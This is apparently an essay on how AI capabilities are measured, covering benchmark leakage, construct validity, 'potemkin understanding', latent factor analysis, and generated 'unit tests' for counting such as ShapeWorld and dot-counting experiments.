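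The human scores also need scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises comparisons that measure machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. In *CounterCount*, the human answer to each question was the majority vote of 25 people. If each person were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The human score of 97.5% therefore shows that the right answer is visible in the pictures, but a typical person may have been less accurate. The experiment with animals' legs scored people individually, although only 78 took part and each saw only five edited animals. Its human score of 94% is better evidence that one person who looks for two seconds can usually count to five.

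## Benchmarks for general-purpose models

Developers usually test general-purpose language models on exam-style questions. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. People often take a high score as evidence of "reasoning" or "understanding", abilities that are much broader than counting and harder to define.

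### Exams instead of held-out data

Researchers first evaluated large language models with an ordinary held-out test. As Kearns (2025) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they trained the models to predict the next word in text from the internet, then measured their predictions on other text from the same sources. Larger models turned out to be able to translate, summarise and solve problems, so researchers began testing these abilities with separate sets of questions. These questions are not a random sample of the training data, and because companies rarely publish that data, outsiders cannot tell which questions go beyond it.

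Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a score on a random sample of exam questions is still a good guide to performance on other questions from the same exam. But people infer more from a language model's score than they did from the scores of earlier systems. Nobody says that a program understands vision because it classifies X-rays well, but many people will say that a language model understands game theory if it does well on a game theory exam.

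An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but in July, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* still put the word "reasoning" in quotation marks. The models clearly solve hard problems, but there is dispute over how they do it and therefore what else to expect of them.

### Leaked questions

Test questions that are on the internet can end up in a model's training data together with their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by itself but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, its expected score is

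$s = c + (1 - c)\,a = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.70$

where c is the memorised share and a is the model's accuracy on new questions. From the score alone, nobody could distinguish it from a model that can solve 70% of the questions.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can also benefit from having memorised part of an answer or closely related material. It cites a test in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked into the training data. It recommends keeping some questions secret or generating new ones with a program.

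Some developers check for leakage themselves. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench held up after strict filtering for memorised answers. Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it could not resolve its concerns about leakage.

Even an exam whose questions have been kept secret may test people better than it tests models. Contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. For a person who can solve the problems, larger numbers would mostly mean more work. Bean and colleagues warn that a language model's score on these problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, where such models make more mistakes.

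### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single attempt reveals the mistake.

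To state this formally, let 𝒳 be the set of all items relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation is a function f that gives each item a 1 if it is a valid example and a 0 if it is not. Let f* be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of items for which

$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{and}\ f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$

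In other words, a person who gets every item in S right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose children who are learning to count make only three mistakes. Some leave out the number 13, some count objects in a ring twice because they forget where they started, and some treat touching objects as one. Three pictures, one for each mistake, would then be enough to find out whether a child can count. In each picture, a child who makes that mistake would get the wrong answer, and a random sample might not include such pictures.

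Now let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone for people is also a valid test for models if

$\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$

This requirement is a little stronger than necessary. It would be enough if any interpretation a model might have were one a person might have too. But models can have faults that people do not. For example, models in *CounterCount* often gave the usual number of legs for an animal. A model that always did this could still get the three pictures for children right if they showed only buttons.

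Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every item in a keystone set correctly but misinterprets the concept. The term comes from the fake Potemkin villages.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

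The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classifying, they said whether something was an example of the concept. The items included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students and 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- In generating, they produced an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
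- In editing, they changed an item so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The table shows the failure rates for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
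| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A model that guesses at random gets half of the classifying questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers on this task so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. The 0.55 therefore means about 28% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the rates for generating and editing, so the models did fail 40% of the time on those tasks. Each model gave only 32 answers in the generating task, so its rate there has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

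In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

A second experiment measured this kind of inconsistency. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own answer was an example. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

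*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. This is a serious objection to the claim that no human would give such a combination of answers. (The post also halves all the failure rates to undo the doubling, but only the rates for classifying needed this.)

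Mancoridis and colleagues tried stricter keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. They then counted the concept as understood if the model answered ten more classification questions correctly. The stricter keystones helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model with 95% accuracy on independent questions would meet it only about 60% of the time.

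The study's main practical result is that, for these models, a correct definition of a concept was poor evidence that the model could use it. This result does not depend on a comparison with people.

### Do newer models have the same gap?

All seven models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on their successors. The closest recent experiment is about theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares questions about a character's state of mind with questions about what the character will do. For example, a story might mention that a carton contains broken eggs a shopper cannot see. One question could ask whether she knows about them, and another whether she will buy the carton.

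Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 99.4% of the questions about states of mind right but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model chose the wrong behaviour more often than chance. Its overall score of 51.5%, which also included questions on judging the behaviour, did not show this split.

Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy on questions about behaviour to 63.2%, so many of its errors came from not using information it could supply when asked. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy on these questions to 66.0%, but lowered it from 26.2% to 14.0% on questions that asked the model to judge the behaviour. On another benchmark, one of the three models tested did better on the applied questions than on the basic ones. The gap between basic and applied questions therefore varies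 by model and task, and all of these models were fairly small.

There is less evidence on larger models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of the definitions that the researchers had falsified with reasoning switched on, and 96.2% with it off. But its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on and sometimes faulty with it off, so the nearly equal scores don't show that it understood the terms equally well in both settings.

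### Construct validity and the review of 445 benchmarks

Nobody can directly observe quantities such as intelligence or openness to experience, which psychologists call constructs. Since the 1950s, they have therefore studied construct validity, which is how well a test's scores support claims about a construct.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well the makers of language model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522. That left 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

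One expert read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on the results. A second person sorted the answers into standard categories, and the expert checked the sorting. The table lists some of the main weaknesses and how many papers had each.

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
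| A contested definition (among papers that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Test items taken only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| No estimate of uncertainty or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 46.6% |

Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area, but a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never defended it. The coding also involved judgement. When two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

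Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of solving grade-school mathematics problems. They are concerned about using it to measure "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. A model could reason correctly and still fail by multiplying wrongly. They suggest having models answer with an expression such as 12 × 37 and letting a program calculate the result, so that arithmetic errors would not affect the score.

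### Networks of related abilities

Before testing a claim about something as broad as reasoning, researchers have to say what reasoning is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that they should do this by stating how reasoning relates to other abilities. A set of such relations is called a nomological network, an idea that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955. Researchers can use one without finding a "reasoning" part inside the model. The chain of inferences that Freiesleben and Zezulka described ends with a claim about an ability, and a nomological network makes clearer what that ability is.

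His method has four steps:

1. Specify the network. For reasoning, he starts with a well-supported theory of human abilities, which breaks reasoning down into narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers or judging a syllogism. Other research suggests that reasoning should go with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
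3. Combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, then compare many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores (convergent validity) but not with scores for emotional intelligence (discriminant validity).
4. If the results conflict with the network, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

For counting, a network might predict that models that count well are also good at saying which of two groups is larger, and that counting ability is unrelated to naming countries' capitals. If counting scores rose as steeply with scores on capitals as with scores on comparing groups, the counting test would probably be measuring something more general than counting.

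The fourth step is the hardest, because a conflict does not show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing. This seems risky when the theory is about people, because abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in models, just as models may misunderstand a concept in ways that people do not. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may differ. Comparing tests can expose a wrong assumption, which is an advantage over a keystone, where a model that passes for the wrong reason still gets full marks.

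### Capabilities inferred from many scores

Kearns works in the other direction, from a large table of scores to the capabilities that might explain them. The standard tool is a latent factor model:

$x = L f + e$

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is its list of hidden capabilities, L gives how strongly each test depends on each capability, and e is error. A program finds the values that best account for the pattern of scores across many models. For example, if models that do well on one arithmetic test also tend to do well on two others, the program can attribute the results on all three to a single capability. The researcher then chooses a name for that capability.

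Kearns applied factor analysis to open models' scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. A basic version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. He therefore let capabilities depend on size and allowed scores to level off near 0% and 100%. This version produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%.

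Size may have contributed little to the change. When Kearns allowed scores to level off but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of capabilities such an analysis finds can therefore depend on the choice of scale for the scores.

He also tested whether the inferred capabilities could predict performance on a task the program had not used to estimate them. He left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models' scores on the missing task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The table shows the average squared error on a stretched version of the score scale. The rival method summarises the scores with principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible.

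| Basis of the prediction | All 19 tasks | Object counting |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.156 | 0.661 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.470 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 0.783 |

Both methods that used other scores did much better overall than size alone. Kearns's method did better than the other one on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The other method did better on counting objects.

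According to *Section 2*, from the same online summary of Anthropic's system card, the company combined many benchmarks into one capability score to judge whether AI progress was speeding up. It used item response theory, the family of methods behind the formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues borrowed. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left wide error bars on its score. When items are too easy, even a large gain in ability barely changes accuracy. Under the formula with a = 1, a model of ability 6 gets 98.2% of items of difficulty 2 right, and a model of ability 7 gets 99.3%. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where the analysts placed the change in the trend.

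### What it means that scores rise together

Benchmark scores deserve to be taken more seriously than the faults of individual benchmarks suggest. Across the 19 tasks that Kearns studied, the average correlation between scores on two tasks was 0.64, and scores on some tasks helped to predict scores on others. Leakage in one test or a few wrong labels in another could hardly cause such a broad pattern, so the tests must have something in common more general than the quirks of each dataset.

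Scores on different benchmarks are correlated partly because of model size. Similarly, children's reading and counting both improve with age, so among children aged four to twelve, good readers tend to be good at counting. A teacher would still not use a reading test to find out whether a particular child can count. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. This is still substantial and supports the view that some models are better than others across a wide range of tasks for reasons beyond their size.

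But a correlation of 0.48 leaves about 77% of the variation in models' ranks on one task unexplained by their ranks on another. A model that is good in general is probably better than average at counting, but its general performance doesn't show how high it can count or whether it can correctly count the legs of a five-legged dog.

Even a perfect prediction of a system's score on a counting test would tell us no more about its ability to count than the test itself does. If no benchmark in the collection asks about more than ten objects, a system that counts correctly and an otherwise identical one that can't count past ten will get the same score on every benchmark. Any statistical method that infers capabilities from those scores must then attribute the same capabilities to both systems, however many benchmarks it uses.

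### A safety decision based on test results

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide how dangerous its new model GPT-6 Astra could be in the hands of hackers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

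OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is the company's first model to reach this level. OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use before releasing the model. Both the rating and the protections depended on inference from tests, because OpenAI could try the model on only some of the systems that the conditions cover.

A low average score can be compatible with a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a system in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Judging whether a model has such a capability therefore requires a different standard from judging whether it can count, since a model that counts correctly only 5% of the time cannot count.

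If a model breaks into several well-protected systems that are new to it, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, whatever method it used. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model might succeed with better tools or more time. OpenAI's description of what Astra can do includes the condition that it has the right tools and access.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to examine a similar question about Anthropic's models. Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model can construct an attack on a weakness, but an attacker has to find the weakness first. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a developer who wants to rule out the first of OpenAI's conditions needs to test both skills, separately and together.

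## Tests built for one capability

To test a skill separately, a tester needs items that require that skill and little else. Photographs and exam questions rarely provide such items, so Kuhnle proposes generating them with a program whose settings the tester controls. He calls these tests "unit tests", a term from software engineering.

### How a unit test works

The method amounts to six steps:

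1. State the capability, including the inputs it covers. "Counts up to 20 separate objects in a clear picture" is precise enough to test, but "understands number" is not.
2. List other ways in which a system could get right answers, such as judging by the area that the objects cover.
3. Configure the generator so that each of these rivals predicts a different result from real counting on at least some of the items.
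4. Set a pass mark close to 100% before seeing any results.
5. Assume that the system lacks the ability until the results make this hard to believe.
6. Look for patterns in the errors, add any new rival they suggest, and run a new version of the test.

Pfungst took the third step with Clever Hans when he arranged for the questioner not to know the answer. The fifth step reverses the usual burden of proof, so a gain of a few points on an existing benchmark is very weak evidence of the capability.

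Kuhnle wants tests of AI systems to resemble the tests a programmer writes for a single function. A programmer who has written a function for sorting lists, for example, tests it separately from the rest of the program. She tries an empty list, a list with one item and a list of identical items, even if the finished program will rarely have to sort such lists. Each test gives a clear pass or fail, but passing them all does not guarantee that the whole program works.

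He also describes how testing an ability differs from testing software. Software has functions that a programmer can test one by one, but an ability has no obvious smallest part. Counting, for example, includes counting objects in a row and counting them among distractors, and is itself part of arithmetic. Programmers often write their tests before the code, while a tester of capabilities designs each new test in response to the last results. Another difference is that a programmer can read the code to see which cases it handles separately. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a neural network, so the list of rivals in the second step is limited to those the tester can think of.

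### ShapeWorld

*ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) first described the generator that Kuhnle used for his thesis. The generator draws small pictures of coloured shapes and writes a caption for each, and a system has to classify the caption as true or false. In one of the first experiments, the training pictures contained one, two, three or five shapes and the test pictures contained six.

The program first chooses how many shapes to draw. It gives each one a type, colour, size, position and rotation, and rejects any that overlap too much with others. It then picks a kind of statement, such as one about numbers, and fills in the details so that the statement is true of the picture. To make a false caption, it usually changes one detail of a true one, so that a system cannot spot false captions by their implausibility. Finally, it uses a grammar of English to turn the true or false statement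 into a sentence.

The program discards cases where people might disagree about the caption, such as a square that is mostly above a circle and slightly to its left. It treats a square as being to the left of a circle only if the horizontal distance between them is greater than the vertical distance.

For each kind of statement, Kuhnle trained networks on 500,000 of these examples and tested them on new ones. The networks date from 2018 or earlier and are far weaker than current models, so the results are now useful only as a demonstration of the method. The results also concern what a type of network learns from this training, whereas testers today usually examine a model that someone else has already trained.

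### Statements about numbers

The number captions combined a number from zero to five with one of six expressions, as in "At most four red shapes are squares". Most of the specialised networks got 89% or 90% right, while a simple network that combined picture and caption only at the end got 72%. FiLM, the best-known of the networks, uses the caption to adjust how it processes the picture, and the attention network uses the caption to weight parts of the picture. The table gives accuracy for each expression.

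| Expression | FiLM | Attention network | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most | 94% | 89% | 81% |
| Less than | 93% | 87% | 78% |
| At least | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| More than | 91% | 85% | 76% |
| Not | 89% | 81% | 70% |
| Exactly | 86% | 76% | 64% |

All three networks did worst on "exactly". A rough estimate is often enough for the other expressions. For example, if a picture has about nine red shapes, "at most four shapes are red" is false whether there are eight or ten. When Kuhnle used only captions with "exactly", accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. Some of the 90% accuracy therefore came from captions that do not require counting.

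Overall scores had also revealed little about each network's weaknesses. Most of these networks had near-perfect published results on CLEVR, a popular set of generated pictures and questions that mixes counting, comparison and spatial relations. When Kuhnle retrained them on CLEVR from raw pictures with matching settings, they scored between 68% and 84%, which showed that some were weaker but not why. On ShapeWorld captions such as "The left square is red", FiLM and a network designed for reasoning about relations both reached 97%, while a third network, the multimodal core, reached 78%.

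The coordinates of each part of the picture explain the relation network's success better than its special design for relations does. The relation network and FiLM both received these coordinates, but the third network did not. When Kuhnle gave the third network the coordinates too, it caught up with the relation network. Without them, the relation network did much worse.

Following up a result like this is practical only if experiments are quick. Most ShapeWorld training runs took two or three hours, while runs with the same number of steps on CLEVR's raw images took 19 to 26 hours.

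A failure in these experiments can also come from the training rather than the type of network. When Kuhnle trained FiLM only on captions about relations, it learned almost nothing. It reached about 95% accuracy when he first trained it on pictures with only two shapes. He therefore advises comparing his figures only with others from the same set-up.

### How a network judges "most"

In the most detailed unit test in his thesis, Kuhnle investigated how FiLM determines whether more than half of the shapes in a picture are, for example, red. He adapted a 2009 experiment in which Pietroski and colleagues showed people yellow and blue dots for a fifth of a second.

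The network could estimate the numbers of red shapes and other shapes, then compare them. It should then do worse when the two numbers are close, wherever the shapes are. It could instead pair each red shape with one of another colour and see which kind is left over, which should be harder when the red shapes and the others are on opposite sides of the picture. Or it could compare the areas that the two groups cover, which should fail when the areas are equal.

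He trained FiLM on ordinary ShapeWorld pictures with a mix of captions about numbers and fractions. The model scored 98.9% on new examples of the same kind. He then generated 1,024 test examples for each of 48 combinations of settings. The table shows FiLM's accuracy when both groups of shapes had the same range of sizes.

| Ratio of the two groups | Shapes placed at random | Shapes in mixed pairs | Groups on opposite sides |
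|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2:3 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3:4 | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| 4:5 | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| 5:6 | 91% | 90% | 81% |
| 6:7 | 88% | 88% | 77% |
| 7:8 | 85% | 82% | 72% |

The network that scored 98.9% overall got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when groups of seven and eight shapes were on opposite sides. With random placement, equalising the areas lowered accuracy at 7:8 only from 85% to 82%, so area was at most a minor clue.

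The gradual decline fits Weber's law, under which the ability of people and animals to tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between the quantities. FiLM reached 75% accuracy at a ratio of about 9:10 for random and paired shapes and 6:7 for separated ones. People typically reach 75% at about 7:8. Kuhnle concludes that the network had learned to estimate, because a system that counted exactly would not get steadily worse as the ratio approached 1:1.

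This seems right, although estimation alone does not explain why separating the groups lowered accuracy so much. A second network, trained only on captions with "more than half" or "less than half", had a smaller drop. Nearly equal groups were also uncommon in training, which may account for some of the decline. But neither point makes exact counting more plausible.

### A counting test, worked through

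Suppose a tester wants to know whether a vision-language model can count up to 20 objects of a named kind in a picture where the objects do not overlap and are large enough for anyone to recognise. She uses five kinds of object, such as cups and buttons, and her program generates pairs of pictures whose counts differ by one. The model passes a pair only if it gets both counts right.

| Rival to counting | What the generator does | What the rival predicts |
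|---|---|---|
| Giving a common number | Uses every pair from 1 and 2 to 19 and 20 equally often | No pair with both answers right |
| Counting everything in the picture | Adds no, a few or many objects of other kinds, regardless of the number to be counted | Answers that are too high whenever there are other objects |
| Multiplying rows by columns | Scatters the objects, clusters them or puts them in a grid with gaps | Answers that are too high for the grids |
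| Judging by total area | Gives both pictures in half of the pairs the same total area | The same answer for both pictures in those pairs |
| Estimating | Compares neighbouring numbers throughout the range | More errors as the numbers grow |

Area needs particular care because the number of objects, their average size and their total area are linked:

$\text{total area} = \text{number} \times \text{average size}$

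If six cups and seven cups cover the same area, the seven must be smaller on average, and a model could use their size as a clue. If the cups are all the same size, the seven cover more area, and the model could use that instead. Because no pair can remove both clues, the tester matches size in half of the pairs and total area in the other half, varies the overall scale from pair to pair, and scores the halves separately. A model that relies on only one clue will do badly in at least one half.

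She draws 300 pairs at random from these settings, and the model gets all of them right. If it failed on 1% of pairs in the long run, the chance of such a result would be

$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$

so she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. With one failure in 300, the limit would be about 1.6%. If she wants to allow for one slip, she should say so before the test. The i.i.d. assumption holds here by construction, because the program draws every pair independently from the same settings.

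The 1% applies only to pictures from this generator with these settings, and even there it is an average. Suppose the model fails only on thirteen buttons in a grid with gaps and many other objects around them. With 19 pairs of numbers, three layouts, three levels of distraction and five kinds of object, about one pair in 430 would expose this fault, and 300 random pairs would miss it about half the time. A second round can concentrate on suspicious combinations. (Thirteen is a good candidate if the model has rarely met that number.)

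A separate set of 300 pairs with 21 to 40 objects would test whether the ability extends beyond the stated range. If the tester trained the model, she can keep those numbers out of its training so that the set also tests extrapolation.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, ran a test of this kind on nine models. They drew pictures of 1 to 60 black discs in near-regular, random and clustered layouts. Other pictures had mixed shapes, red discs among an equal number of blue ones, touching discs or very small discs. For each model, they found the largest number up to which it stayed at least 80% accurate. This ranged from 3 for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to add pictures with up to 200 discs for the two Gemini models.

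These limits are rough, and the 95% range for Grok 4.20 runs from 3 to 20. The main set has 12 pictures for each number, and even 12 right answers out of 12 are compatible with an error rate of 22%. The test is better at showing large differences between models than at showing that any of them can count exactly.

The researchers also tested a consequence of the counting rule, that counting objects in a different order gives the same total. They had models put a numbered tag on each object, working from the top left or in reverse. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer 52 percentage points more often when the order was reversed than when the same order was repeated. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was less than one point. Reversing the order should make little difference to a system that follows the rule, even if its total is wrong.

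### Generated tests in text

The same approach works with text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) hides between 1 and 20 items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and varies the number of items and the passage length independently, as Garcia did in his passages about cats. When models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of items grew, even in short passages. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the 12 groups of models, but accuracy still fell when many items were spread over a long passage.

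Dai and Fan had models count identical items, a task where notes are of little use, and reasoning did not help the typical model. Anyone who claims that reasoning helps models count therefore needs to specify what the models are counting.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong answers were often exactly 100 too low, so Dai and Fan also checked whether it was dropping a digit when writing its answer. They repeated the test with answers in words, and again with spaces between the digits. The model was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of its 62 errors in words and 42 of its 58 errors with spaced digits. So it was not losing the hundred when it wrote the final answer, although it could still have lost it while writing out its reasoning.

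A counting test can also rule out an explanation for a different failure. *The Position Curse* (2026) studies models that struggle to find an item by its position in a list, which might happen because they cannot count the items. The paper therefore tested whether Qwen3.5 models could count lists of up to 20 items. The model with two billion parameters was right 78% of the time, the four-billion model 96%, and the nine-billion model 100%, so an inability to count short lists cannot explain the larger models' failures.

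*RELIC* (2025) applies the method to rule-following. Its program generates a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and the model has to determine whether a given string follows those rules. Four settings control the number of symbols and rules, so the program can generate harder problems as models improve. The problems are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. The prompt contains no solved examples, because a model could learn from them which combinations of symbols are common in valid strings and do well without applying the rules.

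### Clues that generators leave behind

One objection to generated tests is that the generator has quirks of its own. In ShapeWorld, for example, a network that saw only the captions should have scored 50%, but it scored about 60% on most kinds of statement.

Kuhnle traced most of this to the combinations of shape and colour he had kept out of the training pictures, such as red squares. A true caption in training could never mention a red square, but a false one could, because the program that wrote the captions sometimes produced "red square" when it changed a detail. The network learned to label such captions false. In one set, they made up 7.5% of the examples and half of all captions were true, so answering "false" to these captions and "true" to the rest would score 57.5% without using the pictures.

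This flaw also affects one of Kuhnle's own conclusions. The networks were right on only 28% to 30% of captions with the withheld combinations, which he took as a sign that they had overfitted to the combinations in training. But training had taught them that such captions were false, so the result is weak evidence that they could not combine "red" and "square".

The best reply is that a tester can find and repair such a flaw. Kuhnle knew exactly how the program made its captions, so he could identify the cause, and a small change to the program would remove it. With photographs from the web, a tester may never learn why a model does well without access to the picture. Knowing how the items were made helps, but only with clues that someone thinks to look for. The objection therefore still applies when a model passes, since an unnoticed clue could explain the result. It is weaker when a model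 fails, provided the items are clear and their answers correct.

### From dots to photographs

Success on generated pictures may not carry over to real scenes. Jia and colleagues gave the same models 50 of the dot pictures, 100 photographs with 8 to 80 objects and 90 photographs with 2 to 10. The table shows how often four of the models gave the exact number.

| Model | Dots (up to 60) | Photographs, 8–80 objects | Photographs, 2–10 objects |
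|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 52% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 24% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 23% | 71% |

The two best models on dots were also the best on the crowded photographs, but Flash-Lite came last of the nine on dots and fifth on the photographs. Counting is also hard on practical drawings. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered only 51.8% of questions whose answer was between 6 and 10.

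A defender of unit tests can say that counting is only one of the skills needed to count objects in a photograph. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a perfect score on dots, so it can probably count to 60 in at least some cases, and the next test should look at how it finds objects in a crowd. Its numbered tags give some evidence about this. Across dots and crowded photographs, it left out about 14 of every 100 objects but tagged only about one twice. It may have failed to detect the omitted objects, or it may have lost track while counting, which would be a fault in counting itself. Jia and colleagues note that children who lose track make similar errors.

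The objection is therefore a decisive reason not to choose a model for photographs by its score on dots. It does not undermine the claim that the model can count dots, but it is a reason to limit the claim to dots until tests with other objects support a broader one.

Dai and Fan chose counting because each item changes the total, much as each step of a long project changes what remains to be done. Models with higher counting limits tended to manage longer tasks in measurements by the evaluation group METR, even after allowing for general capability. But Dai and Fan do not claim that a model must count well to do long tasks, or that counting well is enough.

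### Training on the generator

A program that generates test items can also generate training data. *Learning from Less* (2026) uses program-written counting problems to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a computer marks a model's answers and training favours the correct ones. A developer could train a model in the same way on problems from a tester's generator, then announce that the model had passed the test. The "counting" problems in *Learning from Less* also include sums, averages and medians, so a score on all of them together would not isolate counting.

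New items prevent the model from memorising answers, but it can still learn a shortcut that works under the generator's usual settings. Changing those settings can expose the shortcut. FiLM had trained on about 500,000 ShapeWorld captions and still failed when the two groups were nearly equal. Training for a task also does not guarantee success at it. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* trained a model specifically to count symbols, and the model's accuracy on answers from 6 to 10 rose by 12 points to only 49.4%.

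If the model passes under every setting that matters, it has the ability within that range, however it acquired it. But the developer may have trained on settings that leave something out, and the tester may then leave out the same thing. A second generator, written by other people with different objects and a different drawing style, would reduce that risk. With this precaution, the objection is a reason not to rely on one public generator for years, but it is not a reason to reject the method.

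### Abilities without an agreed rule

Counting suits unit tests unusually well because people agree on the right answer. They agree partly because the tests leave out awkward cases, such as half-hidden objects, just as ShapeWorld leaves out squares that are only slightly to the left of a circle. With sarcasm or good judgement, much of the ability lies in handling awkward cases. A program could generate thousands of remarks meant to be sarcastic, but someone would still have to decide which ones were.

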